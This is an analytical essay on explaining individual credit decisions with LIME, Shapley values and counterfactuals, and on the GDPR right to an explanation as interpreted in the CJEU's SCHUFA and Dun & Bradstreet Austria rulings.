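The best-known methods for explaining one decision of a black-box model are LIME, Shapley attribution and counterfactual explanation. They work on any model, including the loan formula, which is a good test case because anyone can compare the explanation with the actual calculation.

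### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It relies on the fact that a small piece of most curves is nearly straight. The engineers take four steps:

1. They invent perhaps 3,000 applicants whose data differ somewhat from hers.
2. They run each invented applicant through the network and record the score.
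3. They give more weight to the invented applicants who resemble her most.
4. They fit a weighted sum to the scores and report its weights as the explanation.

With the loan formula, they would get the formula's weights back. LIME recovers the weights of any model that is a weighted sum, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*.

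With a network, the answer depends on how much the invented applicants differ from the real one. Suppose the network scores people as the formula does, except that it gives 10 points for any stay of less than five years at an address and 40 points for a longer one. The applicant still gets 330. If the invented applicants have lived at their address for between one and three years, the fitted weight for that feature is zero, and the lender could tell her that her address made no difference. If their stays are spread evenly from zero to ten years and all count equally, the weight is about 4 points a year. The engineers have used the method correctly both times, but she could not learn from either answer that five years at her address would have given her 360 points and the loan.

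Engineers also have to choose how many features the simple model may use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists this among LIME's drawbacks and reports that LIME was less stable than Shapley values in its tests.

### Shapley values: dividing up the gap

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. Their method divides the gap between the applicant's score and a comparison score among the model's features.

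The engineers start with the data of a comparison applicant. They replace the features with the real applicant's values one at a time and note how much each replacement changes the score. The order can matter, so they average over every possible order, of which there are 24 for four features. The Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and S runs through every set of features that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the comparison values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. For example, income comes first and missed payments second in 2 of the 24 orders, so that case has a weight of 1/12.

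The Shapley values always add up to the whole gap between the two applicants' scores. In the loan formula, the order in which the features are changed makes no difference, so each value is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the two applicants on that feature. The table compares the applicant with the average of everyone who applies and with a typical person who gets a loan.

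| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Points lost | Typical approved applicant | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 2,400 | 3,000 | 30 | 2,500 | 5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 30 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| Score | 330 | 410 | 80 | 405 | 75 |

When she is compared with the average applicant, her low income is the main reason for her score. When she is compared with the typical approved applicant, the missed payment is the main reason and income hardly matters. Both columns are correct, but a refused applicant presumably wants to know how she differs from people who got the loan. A lender that would rather not discuss a disputed missed payment could choose the comparison with the average applicant without stating anything false.

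Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) found the same effect with a more realistic model in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. They simulated credit records and looked at a refused applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53 per cent of her available credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of people who had just passed, her late payments were the main reason for the refusal. When they compared her with people who had passed despite similar payment histories, and who used 27 per cent of their credit on average, the main reason was her use of credit. They point out that Shapley's rule does not favour either comparison, and that official guidance on American credit law describes more than one.

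Shapley values are also harder to interpret when features interact. Suppose a network deducts 20 points only if someone has both a missed payment and a debt ratio above 28 per cent. The applicant has both, and the comparison applicant has neither. Whichever feature the engineers replace second triggers the deduction, so the deduction is attributed to each feature in half of the orders, and each is assigned 10 points on average. The applicant would probably conclude that she would have gained 10 points without the missed payment, when she would have gained all 20.

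Most SHAP software averages over many comparison applicants rather than using one. The standard version fills in missing features with values from the whole population, without checking that the combination makes sense. If the network also used age, the engineers might score a 20-year-old who had lived at the same address for 25 years. The lender could change the explanations by changing the network's scores for such impossible people, without changing any real decision.

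A model may also deduct many points for a feature that adds little information about risk. Sudjianto and Burakov measure separately how much a feature adds to what the lender already knows. In their example, people with otherwise identical records default 10 per cent of the time, and learning how much credit one of them uses raises the estimate to 20 per cent, which multiplies the odds of default by 2.25. If the payment history had already shown the same financial trouble, credit use would add almost nothing, although the model might still deduct many points for it. A Shapley value therefore accounts for the score but does not show that the deduction was justified.

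### Counterfactuals: the nearest applicant who gets the loan

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to help people understand and contest decisions without opening the black box. Finding one is an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to result(x′) ≠ result(x)

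Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is the changed data, and d measures the distance between them. For the loan formula, four changes to a single feature are enough:

| Change | New score | Distance in raw units | Distance in typical spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment instead of one | 370 | 1 | 1 |
| Income of 2,800 euros instead of 2,400 | 350 | 400 | 0.4 |
| Debt ratio of 20 per cent instead of 30 | 350 | 10 | 1 |
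| Six years at the address instead of two | 350 | 4 | 0.8 |

All four statements are true, and the lender chooses which to tell her. Which change is nearest depends on how the engineers measure distance, so asking for the nearest one does not by itself determine the answer. In raw units, the nearest change is to the missed payment. If the engineers divide each change by how much applicants typically differ on that feature, using the spreads from the ranking of main features, the nearest change is to income.

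If several features may change at once, the nearest solution is even stranger. With straight-line distance on the second scale and the missed payment unchanged, the applicant would need about 284 euros more income, a debt ratio about 1.1 percentage points lower and eight and a half more months at her address. That combination is unsuitable for a letter to an applicant, so engineers usually limit the number of features that may change and exclude those that people cannot alter, such as age. Günther and colleagues add that practical software searches only near the applicant's data and stops when it finds a change that works. The applicant therefore cannot assume that it is the smallest change that would have been enough.

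The calculation also treats features as independent, which they rarely are. The applicant pays 720 euros a month towards her debts, which is 30 per cent of her income, so that percentage would fall if she earned more. With both the higher income and the lower percentage counted, she would get the loan at an income of 2,680 euros, less than the 2,800 she was advised to earn. But if she moved to another city for a job that paid 2,800 and her debt ratio stayed at 30 per cent, she would lose the 10 points for her address, score 340 and be turned down again.

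### When the methods disagree

By the early 2020s, data scientists had noticed that these methods often gave conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 of them had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

They then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset covered 1,000 German loan applicants, and another covered defendants scored by COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on the German loan data, which have 20 features instead of seven. On photographs, however, LIME and SHAP ranked the parts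 of the image almost identically.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and practitioners to compare pairs of explanations and say which they would rely on. Many chose a method because of its reputation or because the result matched their intuition. The paper's finding that 86 per cent had no principled way to resolve disagreements between explanations is based on only 14 people who had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb and five had no answer.

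LIME and Shapley values can disagree without either method being wrong. On the loan formula, LIME's weights make income more important than missed payments once they are on a common scale (50 against 40). Shapley values based on the typical approved applicant put the missed payment far ahead (40 against 5). LIME measures how sensitive the score is to a change, while a Shapley value measures how far this applicant differs from somebody else. The two can even have opposite signs, as for a customer with no missed payments, whose LIME weight is minus 40 but whose Shapley value is plus 20 against the average applicant. A customer who received either number without this background could easily misread it.

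*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a similar pattern in credit. Across a set of loans, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. LIME's top feature, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. The choice of method would therefore make little difference under a duty to name all the important features, but it could change the answer if the law required only the most important one.

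Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but two methods can still give the same misleading explanation.

### When the lender and the applicant want different things

A bank that expects a lawsuit has a reason to choose a flattering explanation of its model's decision, while an engineer debugging her own model does not. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) built their argument on this difference in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, written while the AI Act was still a draft. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the organisation can choose among many plausible explanations and an outsider cannot show that it chose wrongly.

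They supported this with experiments on public datasets. In the German loan data, a common type of black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. The explanations also depended on the model. When two models made the same decision about a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, yet SHAP could explain a shared prediction quite differently for each. A lender could influence its future explanations by its choice of model, before anyone had applied.

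These experiments show how much freedom an organisation has to choose an explanation, but they don't measure how often organisations abuse that freedom. The loan formula suggests that the problem can also arise without a black box, since even with four features the lender had four true counterfactuals and two defensible rankings to choose from. But with the formula, the applicant or her lawyer could work out the other explanations.

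Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for a regulator that suspects discrimination, but it does not help the applicant, who usually has only the explanation.

### How much one explanation reveals

Günther and colleagues turned the doubts about black boxes into a mathematical result. They start with a set of models the lender might be using, such as all decision trees, and keep only those that give the applicant 330 points. They then remove every model that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this makes the remaining set less flexible:

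R(models with the same score and explanation) < R(models with the same score)

R is the Rademacher complexity. It measures how closely the best model in the set for each labelling can match plus or minus labels assigned at random to a group of people, averaged over many labellings. If a set can match almost any labels, knowing that the lender's model belongs to it reveals very little about how the lender treats other people.

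If the lender's model is a weighted sum, an explanation that gives the weights leaves only one possible formula. But Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals and the local slopes that LIME approximates are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size. Slopes are uninformative because one can bend a model very slightly around the applicant to produce the required slope without changing its scores for anyone else.

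The methods become informative if the lender also guarantees that its model is simple, such as a shallow decision tree or a model whose scores cannot change abruptly. Günther and colleagues therefore find it hard to imagine that current methods, used alone, would satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act.

Their legal conclusion goes further than the theorem, because a counterfactual that is uninformative in this sense can still be true. If the lender tells the applicant that an income of 2,800 euros would have got her the loan, she learns a fact about her own case. She cannot infer that 2,850 would also have been enough, or that 2,800 will be enough next year. The result therefore matters most to people who want to change something and reapply.

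*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with a hypothetical 32-year-old who earns 50,000 dollars a year and has 4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan with a balance of 14,000. She plans to save 5,000 dollars a year for two years. She assumes that a higher balance can only help and that being 34 will not matter, but neither assumption follows from the explanation.

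They propose that the lender check such assumptions itself and print the result on a card. On their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German loan data, an applicant is advised to save 100 marks. The advice holds for any larger amount, but only if she does not open a current account, and a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the result. For the loan formula, the lender could write on the card that any income of at least 2,800 euros is enough if the applicant misses no more payments, does not move house and keeps her debt ratio at 30 per cent or below.

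A card would also reveal a useless counterfactual, such as one that works at 2,800 euros but fails at 2,810. Cards for SHAP are more technical, and the sample card is for a doctor rather than a patient. Günther and colleagues have not yet done user studies to test whether cards prevent misunderstandings.

### Whether an explanation helps people contest a decision

Advice about reapplying assumes that the refusal was right. Someone who wants to overturn it needs different information, according to Huang and Grote (2026) in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They count a decision as contestable if the person has enough information to show a serious possibility of error and so trigger a review.

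A single counterfactual will rarely both help a person reapply and expose discrimination, because the first requires something the person can change, such as savings, and the second usually involves something they can't, such as race or age. A lender that can choose which counterfactual to send has an incentive to send one that doesn't expose discrimination. Huang and Grote think a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that reveals an unlawful criterion, even if a smaller change to something else would also have reversed the decision.

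They discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after a personality test. The useful counterfactual for him was that a better test score would have got him an interview. This was not enough for his case, because he also had to show that his illness had lowered his score and was not relevant to the work.

Checking for every kind of discrimination also takes many counterfactuals. A model might reject a black woman and accept her only if both her race and her sex were changed, so the lender has to test combinations as well as single features. With three suspect features there are seven combinations, counting single features, and with ten there are 1,023. A counterfactual cannot change a feature that is not an input to the model, such as recent migration, so the newcomer with 335 points would have to recognise that years at address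 is a proxy for it.

Mistakes in the data are also hard to find this way. If the lender told the applicant only that she needed 400 euros more income, she would not discover that it had recorded somebody else's missed payment as hers. She would find the mistake faster by asking for her file.

Huang and Grote propose letting people try their own changes on the model a limited number of times. The applicant could enter zero missed payments, see that she would have been approved, and know that the disputed entry decided her case. The newcomer could enter ten years at his address. The limit would protect the lender, because four well-chosen trials that returned scores would reveal every weight in a model as simple as the loan formula. Trials that returned only a yes or no would reveal much less and would still be enough for the applicant's purpose.

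*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) similarly finds both LIME and counterfactuals of limited value for contesting decisions. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation challenges only an approximation built by a different system. This is true of LIME but not of a counterfactual, which the lender obtains by running the actual network on changed data. A court's expert could rerun the network on the same data to check whether the lender's statement was true.

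These are mostly arguments about what information people would need, and they do not measure whether refused applicants who receive explanations win more challenges. There is more evidence about trust. Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* cites several studies in which explanations made people trust automated decisions more. This could disadvantage a refused applicant, since a reassuring explanation of a wrong decision might persuade her not to contest it.

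### Whether the law needs a full account

Lawyers can reply that the law never required a full account of a model's inner workings. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) argue in *Get Your Act Together* that computer scientists treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, while the law treats it as a means to other ends, such as contesting a decision or working out who is responsible for it. Article 86 of the AI Act, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), calls for the "main elements of the decision taken", which is less than the whole calculation. The Court of Justice has also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result.

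This is a good reply when the purpose is to help the applicant understand the refusal and act on it. She needs to know that the missed payment and her debts counted against her, what would have been enough for approval, and how far she can rely on that next time, but not how thousands of weights interact. Loredan also notes that people in different roles need different amounts of detail, so an explanation with too little detail for an engineer may suit her well.

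A usable account must still be accurate. The lender can leave out most of the calculation without misleading the applicant. But telling her that her address made no difference in the network with the five-year threshold would mislead her, however simply the lender put it. Gyevnar and colleagues report a related warning from Edwards and Veale that the right to an explanation could be illusory, because organisations might go on making poor decisions as long as everyone receives some explanation.

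Counterfactuals meet the accuracy requirement most easily because someone can check each one against the model. A lender that had to explain a neural network's individual refusals could reasonably send several counterfactuals, covering every feature the applicant can change or might dispute, and state the conditions under which they hold. It could add Shapley values if it named the comparison group.

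The reply is much weaker when the explanation is meant to let a court check whether the decision was legal. The court needs to know whether anything unlawful affected the result, including things the lender would prefer to leave out, and a short selection of true statements cannot show this. The court would have to appoint an expert with access to the network, unless the lender had used an interpretable model.

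## The GDPR right to an explanation and the 2025 ruling on credit scoring

For almost nine years after the EU adopted the GDPR, it was unclear whether a refused applicant could demand an explanation of her own case, because only the non-binding Recital 71 mentions a right to one.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told machine-learning researchers that the GDPR would effectively create a right to an explanation. Article 22 requires safeguards for people subject to automated decisions, and Articles 13 and 14 entitle those people to meaningful information about the logic involved. They reasoned that an organisation can only give that information if a human can understand the trained model. At a minimum, they argued, the organisation must be able to say how the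 features relate to the predictions, for instance which feature matters most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority.

They wanted such explanations partly because deleting sensitive features does not end discrimination. In their simulation, every applicant has a 95 per cent probability of repaying, but a cautious lender approves only those for whom it is statistically confident that this probability exceeds 90 per cent. With records of 500 people, the lender approves every white applicant. It refuses non-white applicants whenever they make up less than 30 per cent of the population, because it has too few records of them to be confident. Explaining a single refusal would hardly reveal this, so they mainly wanted the model explained.

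Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that people had a right to be informed about automated decision-making in general, but no right to have a particular decision explained. They pointed out that a recital cannot add a fourth safeguard to the three in Article 22(3). The drafting history seemed to confirm this. In 2014 the European Parliament had voted for a version that included a right to an explanation in the binding article, but the final text mentioned an explanation only in the recital. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the legislators had left it out of the article on purpose.

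One argument against a right to an explanation of individual decisions is that "the logic involved" covers only how the system works in general. Articles 13 and 14 require a lender to provide this information before it has decided anything, so the phrase cannot refer to a particular decision there. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words and should therefore mean the same, even if the person asks after the decision. On this reading, the applicant could learn that missed payments count, but not how her own data produced a score of 330.

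The drafting history shows that the legislators did not want the explanation in Article 22, but it does not settle what "meaningful information" requires in Article 15, so it proves less than Wachter and colleagues believed. The argument from the identical wording is harder to answer.

Selbst and Powles argued in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, and so must at least help her use her rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also rejected the sharp distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because someone who fully understands how a system processes its inputs can work out how it processed hers. This is true of simple models such as the loan formula, as Wachter and colleagues concede, but hardly of the black-box models that most need explaining.

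In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), Malgieri and Comandé reached a similar conclusion by reading Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22. They argued for a right to "legibility", meaning information that people can understand without an expert's help. This information would cover how the algorithm is built and how the organisation uses it, combining decision-model and system transparency. They also argued that a firm should not escape these duties by adding a human who has no real influence on the decision.

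### When a score is itself a decision

The firm that calculates a credit score is often not the firm that refuses the loan, so even a generous reading of Article 15(1)(h) would have done little for many borrowers. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this problem in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* on 7 December 2023.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked SCHUFA about it, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had not decided anything, since the lender was free to ignore the score.

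If this argument had succeeded, the woman might have been unable to get an explanation from either firm. SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, would have owed her no explanation because it had made no "decision". The lender had made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU closed this gap by holding that an agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 when it calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment obligations and a third party "draws strongly" on that value in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with them. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU also treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

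If the lender in the loan example bought its scores from an agency but kept the reviewer who turns down 480 of 500 borderline applications, a court could well conclude that the lender draws strongly on the score. The agency would then have to explain the 330 points, even though a person signed the refusal. But the refusal rate would not settle the question without a test of how far the score influences the reviewer.

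It is less clear whether the ruling applies when one firm calculates the score and also employs the reviewer. In that case no information gets lost between two firms, so the CJEU's main reason for a broad reading does not apply. The applicant would have to show that the review was a formality and the decision therefore solely automated. The European data protection authorities' guidelines support this argument, since they do not count token human involvement.

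### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU describes how a phone company refused a woman, referred to as CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The company turned her down because of an assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had already sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything more. In October 2019 a federal court found the information insufficient because CK could not tell how the agency had arrived at her score.

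That decision became final, but the agency provided nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, rejected CK's request for enforcement because it thought the agency had already done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna administrative court had to determine exactly what the agency must disclose, so it appointed an expert.

The court also suspected that the agency's information was untrue, because the good score it disclosed to CK contradicted the assessment it made for the phone company.

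The expert listed four items that the agency had to provide as a minimum. The table applies them to the loan formula.

| What the expert wanted | In the loan example | Kind of transparency |
|---|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor | An income of 2,400 euros, one missed payment, and so on | Data |
| The mathematical formula | The starting value and the four weights | Decision model |
| The value assigned to her for each factor | 120, −40, −60 and 10 points | Decision model |
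| The intervals within which different data get the same value | None for years at address, since each year adds 5 points | Decision model |

The last item matters for models whose output changes in steps, such as the network with a threshold at five years. An applicant who has lived at her address for two years and does not know the threshold might wait two more years without any benefit.

The Vienna court grouped the information differently in its questions to the CJEU. It asked whether the agency had to disclose the data it had processed about CK, the parts of the algorithm needed for transparency, and the information connecting the data to the rating. It also proposed a longer list that included the origin of the input variables and the meaning of each rating category. These questions come close to separating data from decision model, but they hardly cover the system. For example, the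 court did not ask how the agency had tested its scores.

### How the CJEU derived the right

The Court of Justice of the EU began by comparing the language versions of Article 15(1)(h). The word for "meaningful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions suggests that the information must be useful, in the Romanian version that it must be relevant, and in the Spanish and Polish versions that it must be important. In English and German the word can also mean intelligible. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so the controller has to satisfy all of them. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words meaning "procedure" and "principles", which became the core of the ruling.

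The CJEU then reasoned that the main purpose of giving people this information is to let them state their view and contest the decision under Article 22(3), which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. It cited Recital 71 and concluded, in paragraph 57, that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced.

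The CJEU used Recital 71, which is not binding, to help interpret an article that is. This answers the argument about the recital, since the recital did not create the right. The judgment does not discuss the Parliament's 2014 draft.

The CJEU did not fully answer the argument about identical wording either. It repeated its view from *SCHUFA* that Article 15(1)(h) forms a whole with Articles 13 and 14, yet it read the shared wording as covering the result of a decision already taken. Presumably the same words require a controller to explain whatever it can at the time, which is more after a refusal than before it. However, Wachter and colleagues were right that the safeguards in Article 22(3) do not include an explanation, and the right the CJEU found is still limited to solely automated decisions.

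Under paragraph 58 of the ruling, a person can ask for an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" when the controller used her data to reach a particular result. The word "actually" excludes the kind of answer CK received. It also excludes a description of how credit scores usually work, or of a model the lender had already replaced when it made the decision.

Under paragraph 59, a complex mathematical formula on its own is insufficient, and so is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's second item was therefore not enough by itself and perhaps not necessary. The loan formula is a borderline case, since it has four terms and most people could use it. A lender that sent the formula with the applicant's data and a sentence about each feature would probably comply, because the CJEU objected to "mere communication"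 and to complexity.

Under paragraph 61, complexity does not excuse a controller from giving an explanation, so a lender that chose a neural network must still give one. The controller must also describe the procedure so that the person can tell which of her data were used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release about the ruling, adds that she should understand "how they have been used". The press release does not bind the Court, but the addition fits paragraph 58, since a list of data would not explain a procedure.

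In paragraph 62, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. This amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which engineers can produce for a black-box model as easily as for a formula.

That paragraph is cautiously worded, though. It leaves the assessment to the national court, concerns profiling like that in CK's case, and presents the method as one possibility. It also has to fit with paragraph 61, and a single counterfactual about the applicant's income would not tell her which other data the lender had used, so she would probably need one for each important feature.

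### Whether the CJEU keeps the three duties apart

The table sorts the holdings by what the recipient would learn. These categories are an interpretation, as the Court of Justice of the EU did not use them.

| Holding | Paragraph | Kind of transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how the mechanism works and the result it produced | 57 | System and decision model |
| Explain the procedure and principles actually applied | 58, 66 | Decision model, and partly system |
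| A complex formula or a list of every step is not enough | 59 | Decision model |
| Show which personal data the decision used | 61 | Data |
| Complexity does not remove the duty | 61 | Decision model |
| The effect of different data may be a sufficient explanation | 62 | Decision model |
| She can check her data and get the real profile through ordinary access | 63, 64 | Data |
| Explain why the disclosed result differed from the one used | 65 | Decision model and system |

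The CJEU does keep data access separate, since CK could obtain her actual profile without relying on Article 15(1)(h).

The separation is incomplete, because an explanation also has to identify the data used. This overlap is sensible, since a complete copy of the applicant's file might include her phone number, three old addresses and every email she sent to the lender without showing her that the model had used only four items.

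The CJEU treats the system and the decision model together when it interprets Article 15(1)(h). "Procedure" can include the calculation of the score, the cut-off and the fact that no human took part. The CJEU had no reason to separate these, since a person contesting a refusal may need any of them. How much she is told about each depends on what she needs to contest the decision.

This limits access to information that serves other purposes. The newcomer with 335 points could learn that his three years at his address counted against him. It is doubtful whether he could also demand the refusal rate among recent immigrants or the lender's reason for including the feature. Neither is part of the procedure applied to his data, although both would help him show indirect discrimination. A court that interpreted "contest" broadly might order the lender to disclose both, but the judgment does not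 clearly require it.

The ruling also gives people a right to a true explanation but no clear way to check it. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify that the agency had really based the decision on it. The CJEU required the explanation to describe what the agency had actually applied, but did not order the agency to hand over the other people's scores that the expert had wanted for such a check.

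### A compliant answer to the loan applicant

Suppose the refused applicant now asks the lender for an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The lender used its own formula, and no employee looked at her application. It could write:

> Our software refused your application because your score was 330 and we lend from 350. No member of staff took part in the decision. The software used four facts about you: a monthly income of 2,400 euros, one missed payment, debt payments of 30 per cent of your income, and two years at your current address. A higher income and a longer stay at an address raise the score, while missed payments and debt lower it. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 370 and received the loan. You would also have received it if, instead, your income had been 2,800 euros, your debt payments had been 20 per cent of your income, or you had lived at your address for six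 years. If any of these facts is wrong, or if you disagree with the decision, you can send us your reasons and ask a member of staff to decide again.

The letter's first paragraph covers the procedure, the second identifies the data, and the counterfactuals follow the suggestion in paragraph 62 of the ruling. The offer of a review comes from Article 22(3), not from the right to an explanation, but it belongs in the letter because the explanation is meant to help the applicant contest the decision. If the missed payment belonged to somebody else, she would know from the letter that the entry was wrong and that it had caused the lender to refuse her the loan.

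A much shorter letter could easily fail. One that said "We considered your income, payment history, debts and address and weighted them according to their statistical relevance" would resemble what Dun & Bradstreet Austria told CK. It would list the data, but the reader still couldn't tell why they were refused.

The lender could send almost the same letter if it used a neural network. Its engineers would run the changed data through the network and report the results. They would have to check the general statements more carefully, because a longer stay might raise the score only from the fifth year. If they relied on a simpler model that imitates the network, the lender would be describing something it had not "actually applied".

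If an agency supplied the score, the applicant might have to write to both the agency and the lender, because the agency might not know the lender's cut-off.

The Vienna court still had to decide what CK should receive, because the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the outcome to the national court. The CJEU's interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar question. Regulators have begun to punish poor explanations. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company 492,000 euros. The company had automatically rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit standing and had not given them adequate reasons when they asked.

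### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet Austria's main defence was that a fuller answer would reveal a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the trade, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula can meet this definition.

Some national laws used to settle such conflicts in advance. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA had to disclose the personal data behind a score but could keep the formula secret. Austria's data protection act generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret of the controller or a third party.

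The Court of Justice of the EU rejected the Austrian rule. Recital 63 of the GDPR protects trade secrets, but this protection should not lead to a refusal of all information. The interests therefore have to be weighed in each case, and a member state cannot fix the result beforehand. A controller that believes an answer would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

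A lender that wants to keep its formula secret can no longer simply claim confidentiality, because an official or a judge will examine the formula and test the claim. The lender takes little risk by showing the formula to the authority, whose staff have a duty of professional secrecy. The applicant gains an independent check, though she may never see the formula herself.

The Vienna court had asked what she must receive as a minimum if only the court sees the secret material, but the CJEU left this to the balancing exercise. The EU directive on trade secrets contains a possible model. In litigation about stolen secrets, a court may restrict access to documents, but at least one person from each side and the lawyers must be able to see them. The CJEU quoted this provision but did not apply it to people who ask for explanations.

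The judgment also does not make clear whether a lender must contact the authority whenever it wants to withhold information, or only after the applicant has complained. A large lender might refuse thousands of people a month, and even if only a small share of them asked for details the lender considers secret, the authority could not examine every request promptly.

Conflicts should be rarer than the agency's defence suggests, since the CJEU does not require controllers to hand over the full algorithm. But a good explanation can reveal a simple model. Anyone who assumes the lender uses a weighted sum can reconstruct it from the letter above. The applicant was 20 points short, and 400 euros more income would have closed the gap, so each euro adds 20 / 400 = 0.05 points. Each percentage point of debt subtracts 20 / 10 = 2 points, and each year at the address adds 20 / 4 = 5. The missed payment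 lowered the score by 370 − 330 = 40 points. The starting value is then 330 − 120 + 40 + 60 − 10 = 300.

The lender could leave the cut-off and the score of 370 out of its letter and say only that each change would have been enough. The applicant could then work out that 400 euros of income counts as much as four years at her address, but she could not calculate the weights, even with her own score of 330, which she can obtain through her right of access. She would lose little, because she would still know what counted and what would have changed the result. An authority balancing the interests might reasonably approve the shorter version.

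The same letter about a neural network would reveal only how the network treats a few sets of data. The trade-secret argument is therefore strongest for the model that is easiest to explain. It would be unfortunate if lenders chose black-box models because explaining them reveals less.

### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The ruling interprets the current GDPR, but the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would change several of the provisions involved. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticises the proposed wording of Article 22 as a move away from the general ban.

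The Commission also wanted to change the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract, so that automating a loan decision could count as necessary even if a loan officer could assess the application instead. A compromise text of May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), appears to restore the description of Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It keeps the Commission's point about contracts but adds that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

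Both changes concern when a lender may automate a decision. The duty to explain in Article 15(1)(h) does not depend on which exception the lender relies on, so the applicant should still be able to ask for her letter. If the changes led more lenders to automate their refusals, the duty would apply more often.

The proposed limits on access requests threaten explanations more directly. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person abused her rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A lender could have used this against the newcomer if he had asked for an explanation to prepare a discrimination claim. Under current law his motive does not matter. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient could demand a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist.

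The Council of the EU replaced the Commission's wording in the May text. The controller would have to show an abusive intention, for example that someone made a request only to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation. This would protect most people who want evidence. But the accompanying recital also mentions requests intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and a lender facing a lawsuit might try to apply that phrase to a claimant who is simply collecting evidence.

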